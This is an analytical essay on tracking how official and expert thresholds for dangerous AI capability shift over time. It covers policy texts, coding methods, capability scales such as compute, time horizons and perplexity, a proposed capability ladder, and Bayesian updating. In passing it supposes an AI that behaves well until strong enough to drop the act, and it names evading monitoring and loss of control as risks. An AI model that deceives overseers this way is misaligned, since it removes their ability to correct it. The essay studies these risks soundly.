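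In August 2026 the Commission gained the power, under Article 93, to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which tightened Europe's response without setting a new threshold. Some members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel saw this power as the earliest plausible route to a government blocking a release. Others expected governments to keep regulating how people use products after release, and thought voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of state action. The median expert put the chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an initial release on safety grounds at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. A tracker that compares only the wording of laws would not show the August change, so the table needs the date each power takes effect as well as the date of the text.

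### China's two frameworks

The Chinese standards committee TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both are non-binding guidance.

In the 2024 version, loss of control is one of many risks. The committee listed it under ethics and described it as the possibility that AI will in future acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. For the 2025 version, the committee made preventing loss of control one of the governing principles and added a scheme for grading risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

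The emphasis changed a lot between the two versions, and the grading scheme is the beginning of an evidence standard. Neither version names an ability at which a developer must stop, so there was no capability threshold to move. The same committee wrote both under the same national leadership, so a change of government can't explain the difference, though a change of drafters might.

In 2025 and 2026, Chinese and American documents both devoted more space to keeping AI under control, but they don't show whether the two governments think AI becomes dangerous at the same level of capability.

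The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so counts of either word in English translations depend on the translator. A change of translator could look like a shift from safety to security even if the Chinese wording stayed the same. Bilingual coders should therefore work from the original texts.

### From Bletchley to Burnham

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit in November 2023, comes close to naming a capability level. It attributes particular safety risks to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". By late 2026, many ordinary products match or exceed the most advanced models of November 2023. The signatories warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control", but they didn't call such models unacceptable, and they mostly promised research and cooperation.

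On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the statement, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI may soon reach a tipping point and begin improving itself without human direction. He wants an international compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

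The declaration marks where risks begin, while Burnham's statement marks something closer to where they become intolerable. Entering both in the capability column would therefore wrongly suggest that the British line has risen from the best models of 2023 to AI that improves itself. The proposed response has clearly changed, from cooperation to an agreement with checks, and so has the urgency.

The declaration and the statement are also badly matched because twenty-eight governments, including the American and Chinese ones, negotiated the declaration, while one prime minister made the statement. A better comparison for Burnham is the speech that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a week before the Bletchley summit. Sunak described a risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely through superintelligence, but told people not to lose sleep over it. The two men put the line in roughly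 the same place but differ over how soon AI might reach it. Even this difference reflects both three years of events and a new prime minister from a different party.

### A changed view or a changed government

When a new government takes a different position from the last one, that doesn't show that anyone reconsidered, because different people are deciding. This applies to Trump's repeal of Biden's order. Trump's order of June 2026 and his accord of September came from the same administration, so the difference between them is better evidence of a change of mind, though it could also reflect a change of advisers.

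In a legislature, arithmetic can separate the two. Suppose 100 members are asked whether they would ban AI that improves itself. Party A has 50 seats and 60% of its members would. Party B has 50 seats and 30% of its members would, so the total is 45%. After an election Party A has 60 seats, and a new survey finds 55% in favour. With the seats changed and opinion in each party fixed, the total would have been

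0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%

Three of the ten points therefore come from the election and seven from movement inside the parties. Some of those seven may come from newcomers who replaced colleagues who held different views. An analyst can check this by comparing only the members who served in both sessions.

### Coding documents step by step

The comparisons so far rely on close reading of a handful of texts. To compare hundreds, an analyst needs a procedure, and has to choose it before knowing what the texts contain.

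Measuring shifts in official thresholds starts with a fixed set of documents. Every year, an analyst might collect each government's main AI strategy, its AI laws in force and every speech on AI by its leader. An incomplete set can mislead. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 covers hacking but not loss of control. Three days later, he issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to ensure that their AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service notes. An analyst who collected only the order might conclude that the administration had no interest in control.

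Next comes a coding scheme, a short list of questions with fixed answers.

| Question about each passage | Allowed answers |
|---|---|
| Does it name loss of human control as a risk? | No / as a future possibility / as a present danger |
| What ability triggers a response? | Exact words, or "none stated" |
| What must the developer do? | Nothing / report / add safeguards / stop |
| Who decides whether a system qualifies? | Developer / outside body / government / unstated |

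"None stated" is different from "no danger". Most official texts belong in the first category, and merging the two would turn silence into confidence.

As with company policies, two coders then work separately, if possible without seeing who wrote a passage or when. Raw agreement between them can make the coding of rare categories look more reliable than it is. In this invented example, they look for mentions of loss of control in 100 passages.

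| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 14 | 6 |
| Coder A: no | 6 | 74 |

They agree on 88 passages. But each says "no" to 80% of them, so they would agree on 68% by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over luck they achieved:

κ = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.63

A common rule of thumb is to require 0.8, or about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. These coders should discuss their twelve disagreements, clarify the definitions and try again on new passages, because recoding the same ones would mostly test their memory.

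Language models can now code thousands of documents in an afternoon, but their mistakes may be hard to notice. AGORA, a Georgetown University research group's archive of AI policy documents, has a machine-written summary of the June order that is marked as awaiting an editor's review. The summary mentions the classified tests but leaves out the 30 days of early access, the clause against licensing and the fact that the scheme is voluntary. A coder who relied on it would leave the response column blank for the most important American AI order of that spring.

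The usual check is to have humans code a random few hundred passages from each year and compare. If the machine catches a share s of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a machine flags 30% of passages in 2023 and 38% in 2026, and catches 90% of true cases in both years. It also wrongly flags 10% of the remaining passages in 2023 and, because of new vocabulary, 20% in 2026. Correcting for these errors gives shares of 25% and 26%, so nearly all of the rise disappears. An accuracy check done only at the start of the project won't catch this, because the error rate changed later, along with the language.

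### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order left the legal definition unchanged, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) point out in *What's In A Name?*, so the federal term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including spam filters. In most technical writing, superintelligence means a hypothetical system far beyond human ability.

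Trump's reasons for the new name had little to do with danger. He had asked for one in July 2025, complaining that he couldn't stand anything artificial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. In the order, he argued that the old term undersold what the technology can do.

For example, an agency might publish 200 pages a month about AI, two of which mention superintelligence as a distant risk. If 150 of the 200 use the new name after the order, the count for "superintelligence" rises 75-fold without anyone changing their view. The count for "artificial intelligence" falls sharply, even though the agency still publishes as much about the subject.

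The rise won't look suspicious, because agencies are adopting the new name gradually, which produces a smooth upward curve much like the one spreading alarm would produce. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for agencies to switch and leaves existing documents unchanged. In December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found a State Department page that used both names and an Energy Department announcement in which six of twelve project descriptions still used "AI".

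Other officials are keeping the old meaning. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu predicted that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near true superintelligence. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. His proposed ban is one of the clearer danger lines from any American official, but a program using the White House's vocabulary would misclassify it as covering even ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

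The order also asks Trump's science adviser to propose a legal definition. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the proposal may include changes to the existing definition of AI. If Congress passed a narrower definition, the word would change meaning a second time.

To keep names for AI from biasing a series, analysts can replace each one with a neutral marker before people or machines code the text. They can also test a machine coder by giving it the same passages twice, once with each name. Any difference in its answers measures the effect of the name, as a split survey measures the effect of wording.

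### Surveys of officials

A survey avoids some of these problems because many officials answer the same question. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Majorities supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more strongly and consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many of the officials surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

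This is rare evidence of officials changing their views over time, and the shift came in the group that was initially more sceptical. But it measures support for regulation rather than where officials place the danger line, and city and county officials have no authority over who trains a frontier model.

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security experts, who are relatively close to decisions about stopping AI development. The survey covered both risk and tolerance for it, so researchers would learn more by repeating it than by counting supporters of regulation again. The policy specialists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are the easiest group to track over time because they already answer surveys regularly. No one seems to have asked national legislators twice how capable AI would have to be before they would stop its development.

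Such a survey would have less random error than one of the same size drawn from a large population, because the US Congress has only 535 voting members. Getting 200 answers would cover more than a third of them, which multiplies the random error by √(1 − 200/535), or about 0.79. On a question where 40% say yes, the margin of error falls from 6.8 points to 5.4. The larger worry is that mainly members with strong views would reply, or that an aide would fill in the form.

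Politicians may give their party's answer even in an anonymous survey. A *list experiment* gives them some extra privacy. Half the members see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "Companies should already have stopped training more powerful AI". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% agree with the extra statement, and nobody has had to say so individually. But with 200 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so the method is far better suited to surveying thousands of local officials than one chamber of a legislature.

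### Talk and costly action

Officials make most of their statements about AI in public and for a purpose. A minister may play up the danger to win a budget or play it down to attract a data centre. The White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting AI model oversight, calling that "government overreach". The law firm King & Spalding sets this denial beside the June order. Six days before the September accord, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued at the United Nations against new international bodies that might constrain innovation, according to Wiley Rein. He may have doubted the danger or only objected to foreigners managing it.

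The standard reply is to watch what governments do when acting requires a sacrifice. How much an observer learns from an act depends on how much more likely a worried government is to take it than an unworried one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government is worried, meaning it privately thinks AI is near its danger line. If a worried government would give a grave speech 80% of the time and an unworried one 60% of the time, because such speeches are politically useful, hearing one raises the chance only to 36%. If a worried government would block its own leading company's product 40% of the time and an unworried one 10% of the time, seeing it do so raises the chance from 30% to 63%.

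The June directive may be weaker evidence than it looks. By this reasoning it should be the best in the American record, because it interrupted one of the country's leading AI companies in the middle of a race that the president wants to win. But most of the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, while the Commerce Department had to do little more than send a letter. Officials may also have wanted to protect a technological lead or assert their authority over a company. If an unworried government would have done the same 30% of the time for such reasons, the chance comes out at 36%, and the directive is no better evidence than the speech.

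Signs of concern about AI are harder to dismiss when a government gives something up. Trump wants American companies to move fast, but after refusing a stricter order, he signed one giving agencies early access to their models. The concession was small, voluntary and limited to hacking, but it went against his stated preference, which makes it better evidence of concern than anything he has said about AI being "too super". Burnham's call has not yet required Britain to give anything up. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A bill that bound companies in Britain while other countries held back would be stronger evidence of concern than a speech.

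## Common capability scales for comparing danger lines

A survey respondent may think the danger begins with AI that can run a laboratory, while a company policy sets the line at AI that can attack well-defended computers and a law sets it at a number of computing operations. To compare these lines, an analyst has to put them on one scale of capability. The scale should give the same system the same score every year and give more dangerous systems higher scores. It should also be hard for a company to lower its model's score without weakening the model. Every measure now in use fails at least one of these tests.

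### Training compute

The number of operations that go into training a model is easy to count and never changes afterwards, which makes it attractive to lawmakers. But engineers keep learning to get more ability out of each operation. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then C operations buy, after T years, what would have taken this many at the start:

C × gᵀ

If training becomes three times more efficient each year, then after three years 10²⁶ operations can produce the capability that required 2.7 × 10²⁷ at the start. The real gain may be larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

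| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁶ operations buy after three years, in starting-year operations | Threshold that would still catch the same systems |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

President Biden set his 10²⁶ reporting threshold in October 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. If Biden's order had survived, its general threshold would not have covered them. A chart of legal thresholds would show no change, even though developers could now build far more capable systems without reporting them.

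If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10²⁵ operations can achieve after about 15 months what previously took 10²⁶. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds therefore equals little more than a year of progress. Errors in the estimated yearly gain also compound. Over three years, a fourfold yearly gain makes each operation 64 times as effective, while an eightfold gain makes it 512 times as effective, so a conversion between distant years is only a rough guide.

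A developer can also get around a limit on training compute by letting a model reason for longer each time someone uses it, which makes it more capable without adding training operations. Hardly any survey respondents could say how many operations worry them.

### Task time horizons

METR, the testing organisation, expresses capability in human working time. It pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This length measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

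The curve has roughly this form, where d is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (d/h)ᵏ)

If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and k is 0.8, an invented value, the 80% horizon is about seven hours. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members to forecast the 80% horizon, so comparing their answers with METR's 50% figures would show a more than fivefold gap unrelated to opinion.

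METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a time horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra (2026) gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

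A danger line set at a one-week time horizon is imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress, which is tolerable for a danger line that someone checks once a year.

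The shortage of hard tasks is a bigger problem. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Even before that, the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at so much of the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added much longer tasks, but its full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. To measure that directly, METR would have to pay people to work on a single task for a year.

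Results can stay comparable over time even when the tasks change. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, it measured 14 older models again and reported that most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals (METR 2026). Survey organisers use the same kind of overlap to link results when they reword a question.

However, the same multiple of time can be a small or a large step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore gets from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone whose danger line rises tenfold may have conceded a little or a lot, depending on where it started.

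The time horizon also measures software work. It bears directly on fears about hacking and automated AI research, but it wouldn't detect a model that was brilliant at virology and poor at debugging. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons. A label like "a one-week system" therefore means little unless the kind of work is specified.

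### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns the next three words of a sentence, before it sees them, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. For N words with probabilities pᵢ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

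Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 in this example; lower is better. OpenAI published its own figures for the first time in November 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, calls these perplexity scores, but they are logarithms, since perplexity can't fall below 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities fall from 2.7 to 2.1.

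On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits would be relative to human ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

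OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the scale eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued for common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

This would be a danger line that is planned to drift upward, with the permissible reasons for raising it written down. The human baseline is the risky part, because if people who work with AI count as more capable, better AI raises the limit on AI. OpenAI avoided this problem in biology by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

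Perplexity has advantages over compute. It reflects gains in efficiency, which a count of operations misses. Testers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve problems, so a limit could take effect before the model has learned to do much. More fundamentally, Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so prediction is what to track.

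Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples, which compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

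| Pair of OpenAI models | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

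The history of OpenAI's models supports the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly every model OpenAI released until the end of 2025.

Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. A drop from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the new pace and around three years at the old one. But Pachocki's expectation is a guess. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About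 the Vase, remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and without such predictions a company can't know which loss is dangerous.

Comparing companies is harder still, partly because their models split text into different pieces, called tokens. Suppose one model splits "unhappiness" into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, while another treats it as a single token and gives it 1/8. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/8, but their perplexities are 2 and 8. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters fixes this, giving both a score of 0.19 per letter. The companies would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI used a small set of its own code files, which it is unlikely to give to Anthropic, so a neutral tester would have to hold the text and run every company's models on it.

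Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a decisive argument against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki never proposed one. Kaplan wants to keep loss as one of several measures, alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI speeds up AI research. Loss may be most trustworthy for tracking while no decisions depend on it. Nobody had a reason to distort the figures OpenAI has just released, but someone will have a reason to once a low loss can stop a project.

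The acceleration in loss hasn't shown up in measures of what finished models can do. As an explanation, METR hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, an analyst who used loss and one who used a capability index would disagree about whether AI progress sped up in 2026.

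### Composite indices

Those indices exist because a single test stops distinguishing between the best models once their scores near the maximum. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, is typical. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

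Ho and colleagues link tests of different difficulty in one model. Each AI system has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores climb from the bottom to the top:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Both tests in this invented example have a slope of 1, so a system two units above a test's difficulty scores 88%.

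| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 50% |
| New model | Not taken | 88% |

The middle model is two units above the old one, and the new model is two units above the middle one, so the new model is four units above the old one, even though the two never took the same test. Ho and colleagues linked about 40 tests and 200 models this way. In simulated data, they could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months.

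Epoch AI, which maintains a public index built by this method, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. It also found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Such an index can run for many years even if no single test lasts that long. But new tests change the estimates for old models, so anyone who records a danger line as "154" should also record the date and the names of a few models near that score.

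The index has weaknesses as a measure of danger. It reduces each system to one number, so a model that excels at law and one that excels at making pathogens could both score 154. Companies can raise a score by training for the tests, and a company facing a limit could lower its score by submitting a weakened version. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

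Similar scores on different versions of an index can also mean different things. The web explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version combines internal tests with public ones. Outsiders can't check the internal tests, and a score of 149 on Anthropic's index may not represent the same level of capability as 149 on Epoch AI's.

### Anchoring vignettes

People can judge a described system, although no respondent thinks of their limit as a number such as 160. Survey researchers have a method for making judgements of described systems comparable.

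King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that mattered to them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans did, a strange result given that Mexicans had recently voted out a ruling party. Everyone then rated the same *anchoring vignettes*, short stories about invented people with more or less influence. When the team ranked each person's self-rating against that person's ratings of the stories, the order of the two countries reversed, because Chinese respondents had been using a lower standard for what counts as having a say.

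The same comparison works across years. In this example, one respondent uses a 0 to 10 scale to rate the danger of the best AI on sale and of two AI systems with fixed descriptions.

| | 2027 | 2028, if her view changed | 2028, if her use of the scale changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI on sale | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Description X | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Description Y | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Where today's AI falls | Between X and Y | Below X | Between X and Y |

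Her rating of today's AI drops from 6 to 4 in both cases, and only the descriptions reveal which change took place.

The method assumes that respondents apply the same standard to the descriptions as to the real thing, and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. It is harder to use for AI because respondents' views of the descriptions themselves can change. An invented citizen with no vote has as little influence in 2028 as in 2027, but a respondent may learn in the meantime that the AI in description X is safer than she thought. Her lower danger rating for X would then reflect a change of view, which the usual correction would erase.

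Surveys can anchor the scale by also asking respondents to rate a hazard unrelated to AI, with its level of danger stated in the question. For example, the question could describe a dam above a large city and say that engineers give the dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any year. If ratings of the AI descriptions fall and the dam's rating stays the same, opinion about AI has probably changed. If both fall, respondents have probably become more relaxed about risk in general or stricter about what they call dangerous.

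### Burning embers

Climate scientists have tracked a similar judgement since 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change draws a vertical bar for each of five "reasons for concern", such as damage to coral reefs and other threatened systems. Each bar runs along a scale of global warming and changes from white to yellow to red as risk rises from undetectable to moderate to high. In 2014 the panel added purple for very high risk.

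The panel's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) compared its new transitions with those of the 2014 assessment. All temperatures are increases since pre-industrial times.

| Reason for concern | Transition | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | High to very high | 2.6°C | 1.5–2°C |
| Extreme weather | Moderate to high | Very similar to 2018 | 1–1.5°C |
| Uneven distribution of harm | Moderate to high | 1.6–2.6°C | 1.5–2°C |
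| Total damage worldwide | Moderate to high | 3.6°C | 1.5–2.5°C |
| Large sudden changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet | Moderate to high | 4°C | 2.5°C |

Four of the five transitions moved to lower temperatures, the climate equivalent of downward drift, and the panel's 2022 assessment continued in the same direction. The panel explained that it lowered the transition for large sudden changes because of new observations and models of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Given such reasons, readers can check a shift against the evidence, which they can't do with a survey median.

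Different scientists write each assessment, so some of the movement in the record may come from new authors. The colours stand for risk levels that are described in words and combine how likely a harm is with how bad and how reversible it would be. The panel left the diagram out of its 2007 assessment, and some of that assessment's authors published an updated version in a journal two years later. An AI version would work better if it were produced by a body that doesn't need governments to approve its summary.

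The diagram works because it uses temperature, which everyone measures in the same way and no company can redefine. AI has no such quantity, but a short, ordered set of fixed capability descriptions could take its place.

### A ladder for AI

The descriptions below are a sketch. Each would also state that one company runs the system, the public can pay to use it, and the company monitors for misuse using 2026 methods.

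| Fixed description | Lines that fall near it |
|---|---|
| A. Answers questions and writes short programs, but acts only when a person approves each step | The Bletchley Declaration's "most advanced models" of 2023 |
| B. Succeeds half the time, without help, at software jobs that take an expert a week | None of the written thresholds |
| C. Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turns them into working attacks, without help | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks |
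| D. Does AI research without people and doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic's AI research threshold and Burnham's tipping point |
| E. Does every task better and more cheaply than people | ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence and, roughly, Sanders's proposed ban |

Coders can place a written threshold by asking which descriptions satisfy it, and should record the response it requires alongside. For a compute threshold, they would place the most capable system developers could build below it that year. This makes drift visible even when the number stays the same. The 10²⁶ threshold, for example, was near A in 2023 and is probably near B or higher now, given McCandlish's figures.

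Each year a panel would answer three questions about every description, in random order. What is the chance that such a system causes more than ten million deaths within five years of its release? What is the highest chance you would accept? Is releasing it acceptable? The first two questions separate the risk curve from risk tolerance, and the third gives the danger line directly. The dam would appear among the descriptions, and the panel would answer matching questions about it.

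Suppose the third question produced these invented answers.

| Share answering "unacceptable" | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% |
| B | 30% | 18% |
| C | 62% | 48% |
| D | 80% | 74% |
| E | 91% | 90% |
| Dam | 55% | 54% |

In 2027 a majority rejects C, and in 2028 it rejects only D and E, so the majority's line has moved up one rung. Ratings of the dam barely changed, so the shift probably doesn't come from a general change in how people use the word "unacceptable". If the median risk estimate for C had also halved while the accepted risk stayed the same, the panel would have moved its line because it thinks such systems are safer.

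The result should be no more precise than one rung, because nobody knows whether the step from B to C is as large as the step from C to D. An average such as "0.45 rungs" would be meaningless. A system might also reach the rungs out of order, for example by automating AI research while still being mediocre at hacking. The climate panel draws a separate bar for each kind of harm, and an AI version would need at least three, for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

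The wording of each rung has to stay fixed, even when it looks dated. In 2030 someone will want to rewrite B because week-long software jobs no longer seem impressive, but doing so would hide the movement the ladder is meant to record. Organisers should add a new rung and leave the old one in place. When a model first fits a rung's description, they should also attach measurements to that rung, such as the model's time horizon, loss and index score. B would be the first rung of interest to fill in, since the best models of late 2026 appear to have just reached it.

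## Telling justified updating from habituation

If a panel rated the same descriptions of AI systems two years in a row, the ratings could show that its danger line had risen because members now think such systems are safer, but not whether they have good reason to think so. Members would most likely say that capable systems have been in use for a while and nothing terrible has happened. How strongly this supports their view depends on how likely it is that any danger would have become apparent by now.

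### What a quiet year is worth

Let p be the probability someone gives that a capability level is dangerous, and let v be its visibility, the chance that a dangerous level would reveal itself within a year. Assume for now that a safe level never raises an alarm. After one harmless year, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

p′ = p(1 − v) / (1 − pv)

Someone who starts at 20% should move as follows.

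| Visibility | After 1 harmless year | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 14.9% | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| 2% a year | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

If visibility is 2%, she would need almost 18 harmless years to learn as much as she would from one harmless year at 30%. Visibility is low if the danger needs a rare trigger, such as an attempt by a skilled terrorist, or if nobody is checking the logs. It is lowest for the case that worries many researchers most, a system that behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

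The formula can also be used backwards to check survey answers. Dividing a respondent's odds after the quiet year by her odds before it, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the visibility she would have to assume to justify the change. A fall from 20% to 5% in one year requires a visibility of 79%. An interviewer can then ask whether she believes a dangerous system would have had a 79% chance of giving itself away that year. If she says 10%, the quiet year justifies a much smaller fall, and she needs another reason for the rest.

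A harmless record at one capability level is also weaker evidence about the next. Suppose she thinks the next level is certainly dangerous if the present one is, and has a 25% chance of being dangerous if the present one is safe. Since her estimate for the present level is 20%, her estimate for the next is 40%. A harmless year with a visibility of 30% lowers the first estimate by about a quarter, to 14.9%, but the second by only about a tenth, to 36%.

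### Getting used to a risk

In biology, habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Here, it means that familiarity moves the danger line up further than the evidence supports. People may come to tolerate more risk, or they may lower their risk estimates too far.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of this in an organisation. It reconstructs how NASA came to launch the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, on the flight that killed all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and the designers had never meant hot gas to reach them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and kept flying. Later damage within their margin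 reassured them, and when the damage grew, they found reasons to accept that too. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. People in an organisation grow so used to a departure from the original standard that they no longer see it as one. She found that people mostly followed procedure, taking small, defensible steps, and she rejects the simpler explanation that managers broke the rules and knowingly risked the crew's lives.

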